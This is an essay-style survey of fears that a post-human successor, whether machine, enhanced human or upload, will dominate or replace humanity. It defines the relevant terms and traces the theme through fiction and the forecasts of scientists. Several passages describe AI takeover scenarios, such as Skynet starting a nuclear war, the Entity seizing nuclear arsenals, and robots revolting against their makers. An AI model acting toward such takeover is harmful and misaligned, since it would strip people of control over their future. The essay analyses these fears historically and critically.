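# Fears of a Post-Human Successor: Fiction, Philosophy and Risk Analysis

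## What a post-human successor is, and how one might arise

A post-human successor is a kind of being that replaces humanity as the most powerful on Earth. No such being exists, but writers have imagined many, including intelligent machines, genetically altered people and human minds copied into computers. The fear that one of these will rule or replace humanity goes back at least to the early nineteenth century. For most of that time, it was discussed by novelists and a few scientists. In May 2023 it made headlines around the world when the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, released a one-sentence statement that ranked the "risk of extinction from AI" with pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton all signed it. In *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, the philosopher and historian Émile Torres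 (2023) replied that some of the signatories used "extinction" in a different sense from the one most readers would assume.

Much of the argument over successors comes from people using one word for different things, so the terms need to be defined first.

### Two meanings of "posthuman"

In the sense that matters for succession, a posthuman is a being that descends from humans or was made by them, and whose capacities far exceed those of any present human. Nick Bostrom's *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (2008) defines the term more exactly, as a being with at least one "general central capacity" that greatly exceeds what any current human could reach without new technology. The paper names three such capacities: healthspan (staying healthy and active), cognition (memory, reasoning and attention, but also the appreciation of music or humour) and emotion (enjoying life and responding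 fittingly to people and events). By this test, a woman who was still vigorous at 170 but otherwise ordinary would be posthuman, though she would have no power over anybody. A posthuman is therefore not necessarily a successor. In principle, a vast population of machines, each about as able as a person, might succeed humanity without being posthuman, by outweighing it through sheer numbers.

Transhumanism is the view that people should be free to use technology to exceed present human limits. According to Bostrom (2005), in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity*, transhumanists want enhancement technologies to be widely available, individuals to have broad discretion over which ones they use, and parents normally to have the right to make such choices for their children. According to *Is Transhumanism the Most Dangerous Idea in the World?*, a "transhuman" is an intermediate form between the human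 and the posthuman. A transhumanist need not want anybody replaced. Successionism goes further, holding that it would be good, or at least acceptable, for AI to take humanity's place. Torres (2025), in *Tech Capitalists Don’t Care About Humans. Literally*, accuses many technology magnates of holding this view.

Critical posthumanism is a school of cultural theory that questions the idea of "the human". Although its name resembles transhumanism, it does not forecast a new species. Stefan Herbrechter (2026), himself a critical posthumanist, distinguishes two readings of the word in *Eleven Takes on Critical Posthumanism*. "Posthuman-ism" is talk about the posthuman, a figure that comes after humans, while "post-humanism" is a position that comes after humanism, the tradition that treats human beings as exceptional and radically different from animals and objects. Critical posthumanists use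 the word in the second sense. They criticise how humans see themselves and do not propose to replace them. Transhumanists keep humanism and carry it further, and Francesca Ferrando (2013), in *Posthumanism, Transhumanism, Antihumanism, Metahumanism, and New Materialisms*, therefore describes their position as "ultra-humanism".

The literary theorist N. Katherine Hayles uses "posthuman" in a different sense from Bostrom's in *How We Became Posthuman* (1999), though a reader who knew only the title could easily take the book for a report that the successor has arrived. Hayles describes someone at a computer screen who must tell, from typed replies alone, which of two hidden correspondents is a human and which a machine, as in the "imitation game" that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. She concludes that whatever the person decides, "you have already become posthuman", because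 that person's will and perception now run through a circuit that includes machines. Playing the game doesn't make anyone posthuman by Bostrom's definition, since it doesn't extend anyone's memory or lifespan. Hayles is announcing the end of "a certain conception of the human", that of an autonomous individual in command of its own choices, and she doubts that it ever fitted more than the fraction of people with wealth, power and leisure. Bostrom says in a footnote that her concept is "completely different" from his.

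Transhumanism and posthumanism are also easy to confuse because of their shared history. Ferrando points out that both took shape in the late 1980s and early 1990s, with an interest in similar topics and a belief that the human is not fixed. Some transhumanists use "posthuman" for the condition they expect to follow the present one, so the word has different meanings in the two literatures.

### Three routes to a successor

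Most of the recent warnings concern machines built from scratch. In Torres's version, computer scientists create a population of intelligent machines, and *Homo sapiens* then dwindles until no one remains. The usual candidate is a superintelligence, an AI that outperforms the best humans in practically every intellectual task. An essay in the magazine Noema calls any attempt to define superintelligence "fraught", because performance on a suite of tasks may not capture the whole of human intelligence. Such machines would have no biological human ancestors and would carry no particular person's memories. Any continuity with humans would be cultural, through the languages, knowledge and aims that their makers gave them or that they learned from human records.

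Genetic engineering or implants could instead produce a successor from the present population. Torres imagines a new species of modified people arising within one or two generations, perhaps with computers connected to their brains and treatments that stop ageing. Bostrom describes a gradual change within one life. An adult first gains a clearer mind and a mended knee, and much later celebrates a 170th birthday among friends who use a language grown out of English to share thoughts that unaltered people could not think. This route keeps an unbroken line of descent, because each altered person either began as an ordinary human or descends from people who did. But *Transhumanist Values* suggests that present humans may be as badly placed to understand posthuman concerns and relationships as chimpanzees are to understand human ones.

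The remaining route is to upload human minds or merge them with machines. An upload, also known as a whole brain emulation, is a digital copy of a particular person's mind, run on a computer. Hayles retells a scenario by the roboticist Hans Moravec in which a robot surgeon removes a patient's brain layer by layer, transferring the information in each layer to a computer, until the skull is empty and the patient wakes up in the machine. In a merger, the living brain keeps working and machines do some of its work. Both would keep the memories and character of particular people, and a merger would also keep some of the body. People disagree about whether an upload would still be the same person. Moravec's patient finds his consciousness unchanged, but Hayles, who found the scenario nightmarish, asks how anyone could expect a mind to change its medium entirely and stay the same.

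These routes overlap, and one that begins by preserving continuity with humans may not keep it. A brain implant is at first an alteration, but it becomes the start of a merger if the machine comes to do most of the thinking. An upload that kept rewriting itself might end up with no more in common with the original person than a machine built from scratch has with its programmers.

### Four outcomes

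The route also leaves open what happens to everyone who does not take it. That depends on who still exists and on who decides.

| Outcome | Do successors exist? | Do biological humans exist? | Who decides what happens to humans? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coexistence | Yes | Yes | Humans, successors or both |
| Dominance | Yes | Yes | Successors |
| Replacement | Yes | No | The question no longer arises |
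| Extinction with no successor | No | No | The question no longer arises |

Dominance is one form of coexistence, since successors can decide what happens to humans only while there are humans. Torres suggests that posthumans might keep "legacy humans" in a pen, as people keep sheep, or let them live in the house, as people do with dogs. Humans would live better in the second case, but in neither would they have a say in how they live. Successors could conceivably also coexist with humans without dominating them, since the most powerful kind of being on Earth need not govern all the others. A strong state, for example, may leave a weak neighbour to run its own affairs. The definition does not settle how stable such an arrangement would be.

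Figures that combine these outcomes are hard to interpret. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) reports that nearly half of the machine-learning researchers in a 2022 survey gave at least a 10 percent chance to "human extinction or [a] similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". A respondent who expected machines to govern a large and well-fed human population could have given the same answer as one who expected no humans at all, so the figure doesn't show how many held either view.

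Replacement is also a less clear-cut category than it looks in the table. If parents altered their children's genes a little in each generation, there might be no year in which biological humans ceased to exist, and observers at the end could disagree about whether any were left. The boundary between humans and their successors is much sharper if the successors are machines built from scratch.

### Terminal and final extinction

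Torres distinguishes two kinds of human extinction, both of which appear in the lower half of the table. Extinction is terminal if *Homo sapiens* dies out for ever, and final if it also leaves no successor. Replacement by a successor is therefore terminal but not final.

An asteroid that killed everyone next year, before anybody had built or bred a successor, would cause a final extinction. An AI that killed everyone would cause only a terminal extinction, because the AI would still exist. Torres calls this a technological parricide. Terminal extinction could also happen without violence, if the last unaltered humans died of old age among their modified descendants. By the letter of the definition, it would also happen if every person on Earth chose to upload and nobody kept a body, even if each of them felt that they had survived.

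Torres adds the term normative extinction for the case in which humans leave successors that lack something they ought to have. Consciousness is the usual example. Suppose machines took over the planet and carried on its science and music, but none of them were conscious. Many of the philosophers Torres discusses would call that world as worthless as an empty one. The AI in a well-known thought experiment, which kills everyone to turn their atoms into paperclips, would cause both terminal and normative extinction, but not final extinction.

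Torres sets out these terms while arguing that transhumanists and several allied movements care only about final and normative extinction, and would see the end of *Homo sapiens* as no great loss if the right successors followed. The distinction between kinds of extinction is useful whether or not this charge is fair, but the evidence for the charge is uneven. Moravec, whom Torres quotes, did cheerfully conclude that the human race was in its last century. The line Torres takes from Bostrom is milder. It says that permanently ruling out any transformation of human nature might itself be an existential catastrophe, and a person could believe that and still want unaltered humans to go on living. In the 2008 paper, Bostrom claims only that some posthuman lives would be very good and that most people now alive could benefit from becoming posthuman in some way.

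The definition of "humanity" matters in particular for the term existential risk, which means a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. According to Torres, many people in these movements define "humanity" as *Homo sapiens* together with any successors of the right sort. Replacement by conscious, flourishing machines is not a catastrophe on that definition, but it is a total one if "humanity" means only the species. Two analysts could therefore agree on everything that will happen and still give very different estimates of existential risk.

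### Kinds of writing and kinds of evidence

Three kinds of writing deal with successors. Fiction depicts them, often by extrapolating from the trends of its own time, as Herbrechter observes of science fiction. Transhumanist philosophy evaluates them. Bostrom, for example, sets aside feasibility, cost and social consequences and asks only whether posthuman lives would be worth having. Risk analysis estimates how likely successors are to arise and how much harm would follow. Popular discussion mixes the three, and Herbrechter coined the phrase "science faction" for the resulting blend of fiction, fact, politics and economics.

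The evidence is just as varied, and no one kind can answer every question. Novels, plays and films show what people have imagined about successors, and when, but a vivid story does not make its events more likely. Historical documents can establish which scientists seriously predicted a successor, and they allow historians to test explanations of why the fear arose. Theory can show whether a dominant successor, either a machine or an enhanced caste, would follow from stated assumptions about technology, heredity or competition, but not whether those assumptions are true. Moral argument addresses whether replacement would be a loss, and to whom, but not how likely it is.

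Risk analysis estimates how probable a successor is, but its numbers are considered judgements about an event without precedent. Surveys, experiments and content studies can show what people believe about successors and what changes those beliefs, though a widespread belief may be wrong. Only observation of AI systems provides evidence directly from a candidate successor. It can show what present systems write about replacing humans and what they do when a test or an accident gives them the opportunity, but applying those findings to more powerful systems again requires theory.

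## Novels, plays and films: successor races imagined since 1818

Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein, or The Modern Prometheus* (1818) is among the earliest novels in which a character fears that an artificial being will found a race and endanger humanity. The fear takes up less than a page but determines the rest of the plot.

### Frankenstein's second creature

Victor Frankenstein, a student of science, builds a living creature and later comes close to building another. People recoil from the creature on sight, and he asks Victor for a female of his own kind. He promises that the pair will go to "the vast wilds of South America" and live on acorns and berries. He argues that solitude made him vicious and that company would make him good. Victor refuses, then relents because he decides he owes it to both the creature and the people the creature might otherwise harm.

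Victor reconsiders when his work on the creature's mate is well advanced. She might be far more malignant than the creature. She has sworn nothing, and as a thinking being she might reject "a compact made before her creation". The two might loathe each other, or she might prefer human men. The scene is famous for his last reason, that the pair would want children and "a race of devils would be propagated upon the earth", which might threaten the existence of the human species. He tears the unfinished body to pieces while the creature watches from the window. In revenge, the creature kills Victor's closest friend and then his bride.

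The successor race therefore never exists, and nobody in the novel learns whether it would have been dangerous. Victor's only evidence about what the children would be like is the creature's crimes, which the creature blames on how people treated him. Victor doesn't think of making the female infertile. A day later he feels relieved to belong again to "a race of human beings", and an editor at Romantic Circles, a scholarly website, sees "a blatant racism" in that relief and in the fear that preceded it. The editor adds that Shelley presents the attitude without comment, so the scene alone doesn't show whether she shared it. But she gives the creature the better speeches, and much of the novel concerns what a maker owes his creation.

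Two scientists, Nathaniel Dominy and Justin Yeakel, have supported Victor's reasoning. According to Dartmouth (2016), the American college where one of them works, they read the scene as an early statement of competitive exclusion, the principle that two species living on the same resources cannot coexist for ever if one has an advantage. Ecologists did not formally define it until the 1930s. Dominy and Yeakel built a mathematical model using human population densities from 1816 and added two creatures to it. In Science Focus' *Frankenstein's monster would destroy humanity in 4,000 years*, Dominy reports that the model led to human extinction "in as little as 4,000 years". The calculation shows that Victor's worry is coherent, since two founders could be enough. The figure depends on how fast the creatures breed and spread, and Shelley's text gives almost no basis for estimating either.

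### Butler's machines

In the writings of the English satirist Samuel Butler, the successor arrives through a long series of small improvements that everyone welcomes, so nobody faces a decision about whether to make it, as Victor Frankenstein does. Butler was a sheep farmer in New Zealand when the Christchurch newspaper *The Press* printed his letter *Darwin among the Machines* on 13 June 1863, less than four years after Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. He signed the letter "Cellarius".

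Butler argues that machines have developed much faster than animals and plants, comparing the lever, which he treats as the ancestor of all machinery, with the engines of the *Great Eastern*, the giant steamship of the day. He proposes that machines form a new kingdom of life, as distinct from animals as animals are from vegetables. This kingdom has its own version of natural selection, in which people keep and copy the machines that serve them best. He notes that the watch developed from the cumbersome clocks of the thirteenth century, and suggests that clocks may one day die out as the great reptiles did.

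This leads Butler to ask what sort of creature will follow humanity "in the supremacy of the earth". He answers that humans are building it themselves. They keep giving machines greater power, including the "self-regulating, self-acting power" that will be to machines what intellect has been to humans. He expects the finished successors to surpass humans even in morals, because they will have no envy, greed or guilty consciences.

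Meanwhile, Butler says, humans have begun to work for the machines. He describes the growing number of people who fuel, mend and build engines as slaves bound to tend their masters. Machines depend on people too, because they can't yet reproduce without human help. They need people roughly as people need livestock, so Butler expects them to be kind. He imagines dominance without replacement, in which humans become to machines "what the horse and the dog are to man" and probably live better as domestic animals than they do in their present wild state.

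Butler describes these rulers as serene and benevolent, then calls for "war to the death" against them. He wants people to destroy every machine at once and go back to the primeval condition of the race. To anyone who objects that this is impossible, he replies that the servitude has already begun. The reply is clever, but it makes his conclusion impossible to test, since he counts both a successful war on machines and the failure to fight one as signs that he was right.

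In Butler's letter, humans make all the choices, and each choice is sensible. The machines need not want power or plan anything, which makes his version very different from the later stories in which machines rebel.

He expanded the argument in *Erewhon* (1872), a satirical novel about a traveller who discovers a remote country with almost no machinery. The Erewhonians once had many machines, but a learned man wrote a treatise against them. A civil war followed, and the winners destroyed everything invented in the previous 271 years, a cutoff they settled by haggling. The traveller, who has got into trouble for carrying a watch, translates the treatise as "The Book of the Machines".

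Much of the new material concerns consciousness. The Erewhonian writer asks his readers to imagine the earth as a hot, lifeless ball. An observer who knew no science would have sworn that nothing conscious could ever come out of it, and would have been wrong. He argues that machines could likewise become more conscious than they are now, since a mollusc doesn't have much consciousness either. He adds that if actions that look mechanical, such as a potato sending its shoots towards the light, involve some consciousness, then the higher machines may have the germs of it too. If they involve none, then conscious humans descended from things without consciousness, and conscious machines could descend from machines without it.

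He also makes the policy more precise. He fears the rate at which machines are changing, not any existing machine, and would destroy the most advanced of them while admitting that they are harmless. His example is the steam whistle, with which one locomotive already "calls" to another. He can imagine a time when the machine will hear the warning itself, though for now a driver has to. He does not think it safe to rely on "the moral sense of any machine".

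In the next chapter the writer makes the argument about dependence more concrete by explaining why nobody can simply switch off steam. Steam power has allowed the population to grow, so suddenly withdrawing it would be like doubling the number of mouths without adding any food, and society would break down. The choice is between great suffering now and gradual demotion later, and he complains that many people seem content with the demotion. They argue for a comfortable life as domestic animals, as Cellarius himself had in 1863, but the writer calls such a life dishonourable.

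Butler then presents the opposing view through a rival Erewhonian author, who holds that machines are extra limbs worn outside the body and that a person with a spade has a longer arm. An essay on the website Critical Posthumanism points out that both authors assume humans should control their tools, although both also undermine that assumption. Even the opponent of machines concedes that machines made "Man's very soul", because living with them has shaped how people think and feel. If so, a people who gave up all their machines would lose part of what had made them human, and Butler's call to return to the primeval condition would defeat its own purpose.

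### Was Butler joking?

Butler twice denied that he meant the theory seriously. In a private letter to Darwin on 11 May 1872, he called it "obviously absurd" and said he had first worked it out "for mere fun". By the time he put it in *Erewhon*, he was using it to show how easily an ingenious writer can make nonsense plausible. His real target was *The Analogy of Religion* (1736), in which the theologian Joseph Butler had defended Christianity by comparing it with the order of nature. He told Darwin he had concealed this partly because *Erewhon* already contained as much heterodoxy as it could carry. He repeated the denial publicly later that year in the *Preface to Second Edition*, where he regretted that reviewers had taken the chapters for an attack on Darwin. He also hinted that the natural target for "the specious misuse of analogy" was another book, which he wouldn't name.

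Butler gave both explanations after publication, when he was anxious not to offend Darwin. He kept returning to the idea, which suggests more interest than a joke usually needs. His *Preface to the Revised Edition*, written some thirty years later, records that he rewrote and enlarged the newspaper letter for a London paper in 1865 and did so again for the novel. He also wrote a companion article from the opposite point of view. *Canterbury Pieces* (1914), a collection of his New Zealand journalism, reprints it as "Lucubratio Ebria", roughly "a drunken night's work". He assured friends that it contained hardly a sentence "written without deliberation" and that he had written it on tea, not whiskey.

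Butler said that companion article led to the theory in his book *Life and Habit* that heredity and instinct are forms of memory. He believed this theory "quite sound". In *Samuel Butler's Contributions to Biological Philosophy*, the philosopher Barry Allen (2023) calls him "a satirist captured by a serious thought". Butler's friends complained that they could never tell whether he was in earnest, and he admitted that he had not believed the theory when he started writing about it. His writing about machines may have followed the same pattern, but the belief he arrived at was about living things. These documents show that he took the likeness between organisms and machines seriously, but not that he expected machines to rule people.

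Whether Butler was joking doesn't affect the quality of his argument, but his confession implies that he knew of a flaw. The flaw is most likely in the step from depending on machines to being ruled by them. People spend their days tending wheat and would starve without it, but wheat doesn't rule them, because ruling requires making decisions. Butler gives his machines that ability only by analogy, when he declares that self-regulation will be to them what intellect is to humans. The governor on a steam engine regulates only its speed. Modern theorists who argue that selection will favour machines over people have to fill the same gap.

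### Victorian descendants

*Erewhon* appeared ten months after another novel about humanity's replacement, and many readers assumed that Butler had copied it. He denied this too, writing that he had nearly finished his own book before he saw the first advertisement for the other, and that he was surprised on reading it to find "many little points of similarity".

In *The Coming Race*, which the politician and novelist Edward Bulwer Lytton published anonymously in 1871, humanity's rival is a people called the Vril-ya. An American finds them living underground after he falls into a chasm in a mine. They control vril, an energy that gives them telepathic and telekinetic powers, as Anna McCullough explains in *Underground aliens and the future of humanity in 1871*. Vril is also such a destructive weapon that they have given up war. Humans on the surface had no part in creating the Vril-ya and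 don't know that they exist.

Bulwer Lytton used the Vril-ya to mock the politics of his day. According to Standard Ebooks, the narrator of *The Coming Race* boasts of the United States, then learns that the Vril-ya call democracy "Koom-Posh" and regard it as government by the ignorant. Their own society has no rivalry or ambition, and the narrator is soon eager to leave. He escapes and, in the study guide SuperSummary's paraphrase, warns that the Vril-ya will one day run out of room, return to the surface and destroy humankind if they have to. They bear humans no grudge and would destroy them only because they were in the way.

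In H. G. Wells's *The Time Machine* (1895), the successors are our own descendants, and they have declined. A traveller reaches the year 802,701 and meets the Eloi, who are small, pretty and incurious. He later discovers the Morlocks, who live underground, run the machinery, clothe the Eloi and eat them. After discarding several other explanations, he concludes that the split between capitalists and labourers hardened over many generations into two species, though he admits that this may be wrong too. In his account, the upper class grew feeble in comfort, and the workers began to eat their former masters when other food ran short. Neither species could match an ordinary Victorian in intelligence, so neither is posthuman by Bostrom's test, though together they have succeeded humanity. Wells was attacking both the class system and the assumption that evolution leads upwards.

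### Artificial workers and designed species

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word "robot", from the Czech *robota*, meaning forced labour. Čapek's robots are artificial people made of flesh rather than metal. An island factory sells them by the hundred thousand as cheap workers, and its manager, Domin, hopes they will free humanity from toil. Governments buy them as soldiers. People stop working and then stop having children. Helena, a visitor who pities the robots and later marries Domin, persuades one of the scientists to make them more like humans, and the altered robots learn to resent their masters. They kill everyone except Alquist, a builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands as they do.

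The robots nearly die out after their victory, because Helena has burned the only copy of the formula for making them and they can't reproduce. Then Alquist finds that two of them have fallen in love and that each will die to save the other. He sends them out into the world as a new Adam and Eve. Čapek was criticising the industrial dream of production without labour, and he made the dreamers decent people. Humanity is replaced at the end of the play, but its heirs have acquired the quality that Čapek seems to have valued most in humans.

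Olaf Stapledon's *Last and First Men* (1930) extends the idea over two billion years and eighteen human species, of which present humans are the first. Some species evolve naturally, while others are designed by their predecessors. The Third Men breed the Fourth, enormous brains housed in towers, which enslave their makers. The brains eventually recognise that they can't understand everything they want to without bodies and ordinary feelings, so they design the Fifth Men, a complete and healthy species that later destroys the brains. The book offers no single lesson about whether a successor is good or bad. In his preface, Stapledon described it as an attempt at myth, not prophecy. He wanted readers to see their own species as a stage in something longer, and his narrator, one of the last men, looks back on all the earlier species with affection.

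### Mutants and breeding programmes

A. E. van Vogt's *Slan*, which the magazine *Astounding Science-Fiction* serialised in 1940, takes the successor's side. Slans are telepaths with golden tendrils in their hair, and they are stronger and cleverer than ordinary people. The police hunt them and kill Jommy Cross's mother when he is nine. The novel follows Jommy as he hides, grows up and searches for other slans. Slans arose by natural mutation, although most humans believe that a scientist manufactured them. Kier Gray, the dictator in whose name the police hunt them, is secretly a slan. Van Vogt wrote for readers who might enjoy imagining themselves as misunderstood superior beings, and science fiction enthusiasts adopted the slogan "fans are slans". A less sympathetic reader could find the persecutors' fears confirmed, since a hidden and more capable people has taken control of the government.

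Frank Herbert set *Dune* (1965) thousands of years after a war of the kind Butler had demanded. The novel's glossary describes this "Butlerian Jihad" as a crusade against "computers, thinking machines, and conscious robots" that lasted for most of a century. Sci Phi Journal, a science fiction magazine, quotes the entry and treats the name as an allusion to *Erewhon*. The victors left a commandment against making any machine "in the likeness of a human mind". In one character's account, however, the enslavers were humans rather than machines. People handed their thinking over to machines in the hope of becoming free, she explains, but this only allowed "other men with machines to enslave them".

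Without computers, Herbert's civilisation improves people. It trains some as living calculators, while a religious order runs a secret breeding programme over many generations to produce a man who can see the future. The programme succeeds a generation early with Paul Atreides, whom the order can't control, and his followers wage war across the galaxy. Herbert's stated concern was the danger of charismatic leaders, but his plot also suggests that when one route to superhuman abilities is banned, people who want them may look for another.

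### Films, and a television series of 2025

James Cameron's *The Terminator* (1984) explains the rise of its machine successor in one short speech. The American military builds a defence network, Skynet, connects it to everything and trusts it to run the nation's forces. Skynet becomes intelligent, concludes that all humans are a threat and starts a nuclear war "in a microsecond". Humans are at fault for delegating too much. The rest of the film follows a machine from the future as it hunts the woman whose son will lead the human resistance.

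In Andrew Niccol's *Gattaca* (1997), genetically selected people come to dominate society without a war. Parents who can afford it select their best embryos, and employers test everyone's genes. Genetic discrimination is illegal but universal. Vincent, who was conceived in the ordinary way, has a probable heart defect and no prospect of a better job than cleaning, so he borrows the identity of a man with perfect genes to become an astronaut. Niccol uses his success to argue against treating genes as destiny. Most of the "valids" who hold the good jobs are just healthy and able, and few would count as posthuman, but they dominate because the people who run institutions believe they are superior.

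In *The Matrix* (1999), by the Wachowskis, machines have already defeated humanity. They keep humans in tanks as a source of energy and occupy their minds with a simulation of the late twentieth century. The rebels' leader admits that nobody remembers which side struck first, only that humans darkened the sky to deprive the machines of sunlight. The villain, Agent Smith, a program that polices the simulation, makes a successionist argument when he compares humans with the dinosaurs and tells a prisoner that the future belongs to machines. The Wachowskis were more interested in how people can know what is real, but a companion collection of short films, *The Animatrix* (2003), shows how the war began. Humans persecute intelligent robots and refuse to recognise their nation, and the machines fight only after attempts at peace have failed.

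Noah Hawley's television series *Alien: Earth* (2025) combines all three routes to a successor. Its corporations compete to defeat death with cyborgs (people with mechanical parts), synthetic people, and "hybrids", artificial bodies that contain human minds. One company puts the minds of dying children into strong adult bodies that won't age, and treats these hybrids as its property. By the end of the first season the hybrids have locked up their makers, and their leader, Wendy, announces that they now rule. Hawley directs his anger mainly at the company. The film *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning* (2025) returns to the hostile machine. An AI called the Entity takes over the world's nuclear arsenals one country at a time, with the help of human followers who welcome the coming destruction.

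### The recurring plots

Most of these stories use one or more of five plots.

| Plot | How the successor gains power | Examples | Is the successor also a victim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revolt | Beings made to serve turn on their makers | *R.U.R.*, *The Terminator*, *Alien: Earth* | Often, as a slave or as property |
| Slow dependence | People hand over tasks until they can't take them back | Butler's letter, *Erewhon* | No |
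| Hereditary caste | An inherited division hardens | *The Time Machine*, *Gattaca* | Rarely, though Wells's Morlocks descend from an oppressed class |
| Hidden mutants | A stronger people grows up unnoticed | *Slan*; in part *The Coming Race* | In *Slan*, yes |
| Peaceful inheritance | Humans or their heirs hand the future on | The last scene of *R.U.R.*, parts of *Last and First Men* | No |

*Frankenstein* doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories. Victor's fear that a race will multiply in a distant wilderness belongs with the stories of hidden mutants, but he actually faces a revolt by a single creature.

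When the successor is a victim, humans bring on the danger by their own cruelty. Shelley's creature, Čapek's robots and Hawley's hybrids all become violent after people reject, exploit or own them, and a reader could reasonably conclude that better treatment would have prevented the disaster. Better treatment would not help in Butler's story, where humans lose their position by looking after machines with great care. In *Gattaca*, the victims are instead the unaltered humans. Two people who say they fear a successor may therefore want opposite remedies, depending on which plot they have in mind.

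### The limits of fiction as evidence

A dated story proves that by then somebody had imagined a given successor and expected an audience to care. The idea of losing control to machines through convenience appears in Butler's letter, which predates the electric light bulb, so it can't be a by-product of computers or of films about them. Agreement between stories proves much less. Butler and Bulwer Lytton independently wrote similar books, but both were writing in the decade or so after *On the Origin of Species*, and that shared influence explains the resemblance without either having foreseen the future.

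Stories also need things that the world doesn't, most obviously a conflict between sides that an audience can follow. The human farm in *The Matrix* makes no sense as a power station, because a body gives off less energy than it takes in as food, but the film needs living humans for its heroes to rescue. Skynet has to fail to exterminate humanity for the same reason. Slow dependence on machines gives a dramatist very little to stage. Even Butler added a civil war, fought between humans, when he turned his letter into part of a novel.

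These stories also need motives. Čapek's robots are obedient until a scientist alters them, a change Čapek needed because creatures without resentment would have no reason to revolt. Shelley's creature is driven by loneliness, and Skynet by fear. An actual machine might have none of these feelings, and so lack the usual reason for a war, but it might still do great harm, as Butler's machines take over the earth without wanting anything. Fiction therefore probably gives too much weight to hatred and open battle, and too little to changes that no one intends. The far-fetched plots of the best-known films are not a reason to dismiss the whole subject.

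## Scientists' prophecies, and how historians explain the fear

From the 1920s onwards, several working scientists forecast a successor to humanity in non-fiction, some citing Butler. Butler could disown his theory as satire, but these scientists presented their forecasts as their own opinions. A few also gave dates, which later readers can check.

### Haldane's children and Bernal's brains

The biochemist J. B. S. Haldane first read *Daedalus; or, Science and the Future* (1924) to the Heretics, a Cambridge discussion society, in February 1923. In it he recalled a battle of 1915 in which the shell-bursts looked like the protagonists and the men like their servants. The memory led him to ask whether "Samuel Butler's even more horrible vision" was correct and machines would eventually take control of the planet from humanity.

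Haldane then turned mostly from machines to biology, where he expected the next great changes. He described them through a history essay that "a rather stupid undergraduate" writes 150 years later. In the essay, two scientists produce the first ectogenetic child, grown entirely outside the womb, in 1951. France makes 60,000 such children a year by 1968, and by the student's time women in his country give birth to fewer than 30 per cent of children. A small, carefully chosen group supplies the eggs and sperm, so each generation surpasses the last in everything from music to honesty. Speaking for himself, Haldane called this neither impossible nor improbable. He joked that voters might one day elect a candidate who promised their great-grandchildren a prehensile tail.

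Haldane admitted in his introduction that he meant to shock. He dwelt freely on horrible possibilities, as *Daedalus and Icarus Revisited* in The New Atlantis points out, though readers often take him for an optimist. He ended with the scientist of the future, "conscious of his ghastly mission, and proud of it", and said that nobody could tell whether humanity would survive its new powers.

Haldane's date for ectogenesis was too early. The first child conceived outside the body was born in 1978, and she grew in her mother's womb. The Progress Educational Trust's *100 Years of Daedalus* quotes the legal scholar Chloe Romanis as saying that full ectogenesis is still not scientifically possible, although researchers are working on a partial version for premature babies. Haldane's forecast for wind power was too late. He thought England might run on windmills and stored hydrogen in four hundred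 years, but wind farms were supplying its grid within seventy.

*Daedalus* forecasts improved humans but not a new species. Haldane went further in "The Last Judgment", a story set forty million years in the future. As The New Atlantis summarises it, people wreck the Earth by drawing too much power from the tides, but by then some of them have spent ten thousand years breeding a driven, unhappy offshoot of humanity that can live on Venus. The story influenced Stapledon's *Last and First Men*.

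In *The World, the Flesh and the Devil*, the crystallographer J. D. Bernal (1929) proposed surgery because he thought that breeding, "the favourite of Mr J. B. S. Haldane", would be slow and would eventually reach the limits of flesh and blood. A person would first spend 60 to 120 years in an ordinary body, dancing, writing poetry and making love, in what Bernal called a larval stage. Surgeons would then move the brain into a short cylinder with an artificial blood supply and connect it to new senses and limbs. Brains could also connect to one another by wire or radio to form a compound mind, which would outlive its members because new brains would replace those that died.

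In his last chapter, Bernal guessed that the people who made this change would be scientists and those who thought like them, perhaps a tenth of the world's population. The rest, "given peace, plenty and freedom", might leave these eccentrics alone until it was too late to stop them. If the Earth proved too small for both, Bernal wrote, the altered beings would have to reduce the numbers of the others "in self-defense", an outcome that tends towards replacement. He thought space travel offered a convenient alternative. The new beings could move away and still dominate humans completely, keeping the Earth as "a human zoo" managed so intelligently that its inhabitants would never notice.

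He also gave two reasons why the split might not happen. Science needs ordinary workers and has to recruit talent from every class, and scientists feel part of humanity. He thought they would be horrified to hear they were creating a new species. But he expected both obstacles to weaken with time, and warned that scientists' curiosity "may be stronger than their humanity".

Bernal wrote dispassionately because he believed a forecaster must first put aside all desire for one future or another. He gave his scheme, "or something like it", about an even chance. He offered no calculation or date, so nobody can test the estimate. In a foreword of November 1968, he noted that energy supplies had far exceeded his predictions and that space travel had become real. He also found his psychology too Freudian and thought the closing chapters needed the most alteration, but he didn't say whether he still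 gave his scheme an even chance.

### Machine successors, from Turing to Joy

In *Can digital computers think?*, a talk the BBC broadcast on 15 May 1951, the mathematician Alan Turing considered what would follow if machines could think. They might think more intelligently than people do, he said, "and then where should we be?" *Mocking AI Panic* (2015), an article about later alarms, cites his view that the prospect was "remote" but "not astronomically remote", and that if it came at all, it would almost certainly come within the next millennium.

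Turing cited Butler in another talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (c. 1951), given on a radio discussion programme made in Manchester. Once machines had begun to think, he said, they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", because they would not die and could sharpen their wits on one another. People should therefore expect them to take control at some stage, as in *Erewhon*. His tone was teasing, and he told intellectuals who feared for their jobs that they would have plenty to do in trying to understand what the machines were saying. Much like Butler, Turing didn't explain why machines that outthought people would go on to govern them.

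Hans Moravec, the roboticist whose brain-transfer scenario appalled Hayles, welcomed the succession. In *Mind Children* (1988), he foresees a world in which the human race has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny". The New Atlantis' *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature*, which opens with this passage, replies that such machines would differ from people so radically that nobody can know whether their world would be better. Moravec estimated that a brain performs the equivalent of ten trillion calculations a second, and expected a ten-million-dollar supercomputer to match that before 2010 and a thousand-dollar personal computer to do so by 2030. He expected intelligence to arrive with the hardware, but although engineers had built supercomputers of that speed and price by the mid-2000s, none of them could think like a person.

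Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction novelist, told a NASA symposium in 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He added that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He was more fearful than Moravec, though he hoped that people who amplified their own minds might fare better than those who did not. Humans were still in charge when the thirty years ended in 2023, but 2030 has not yet passed.

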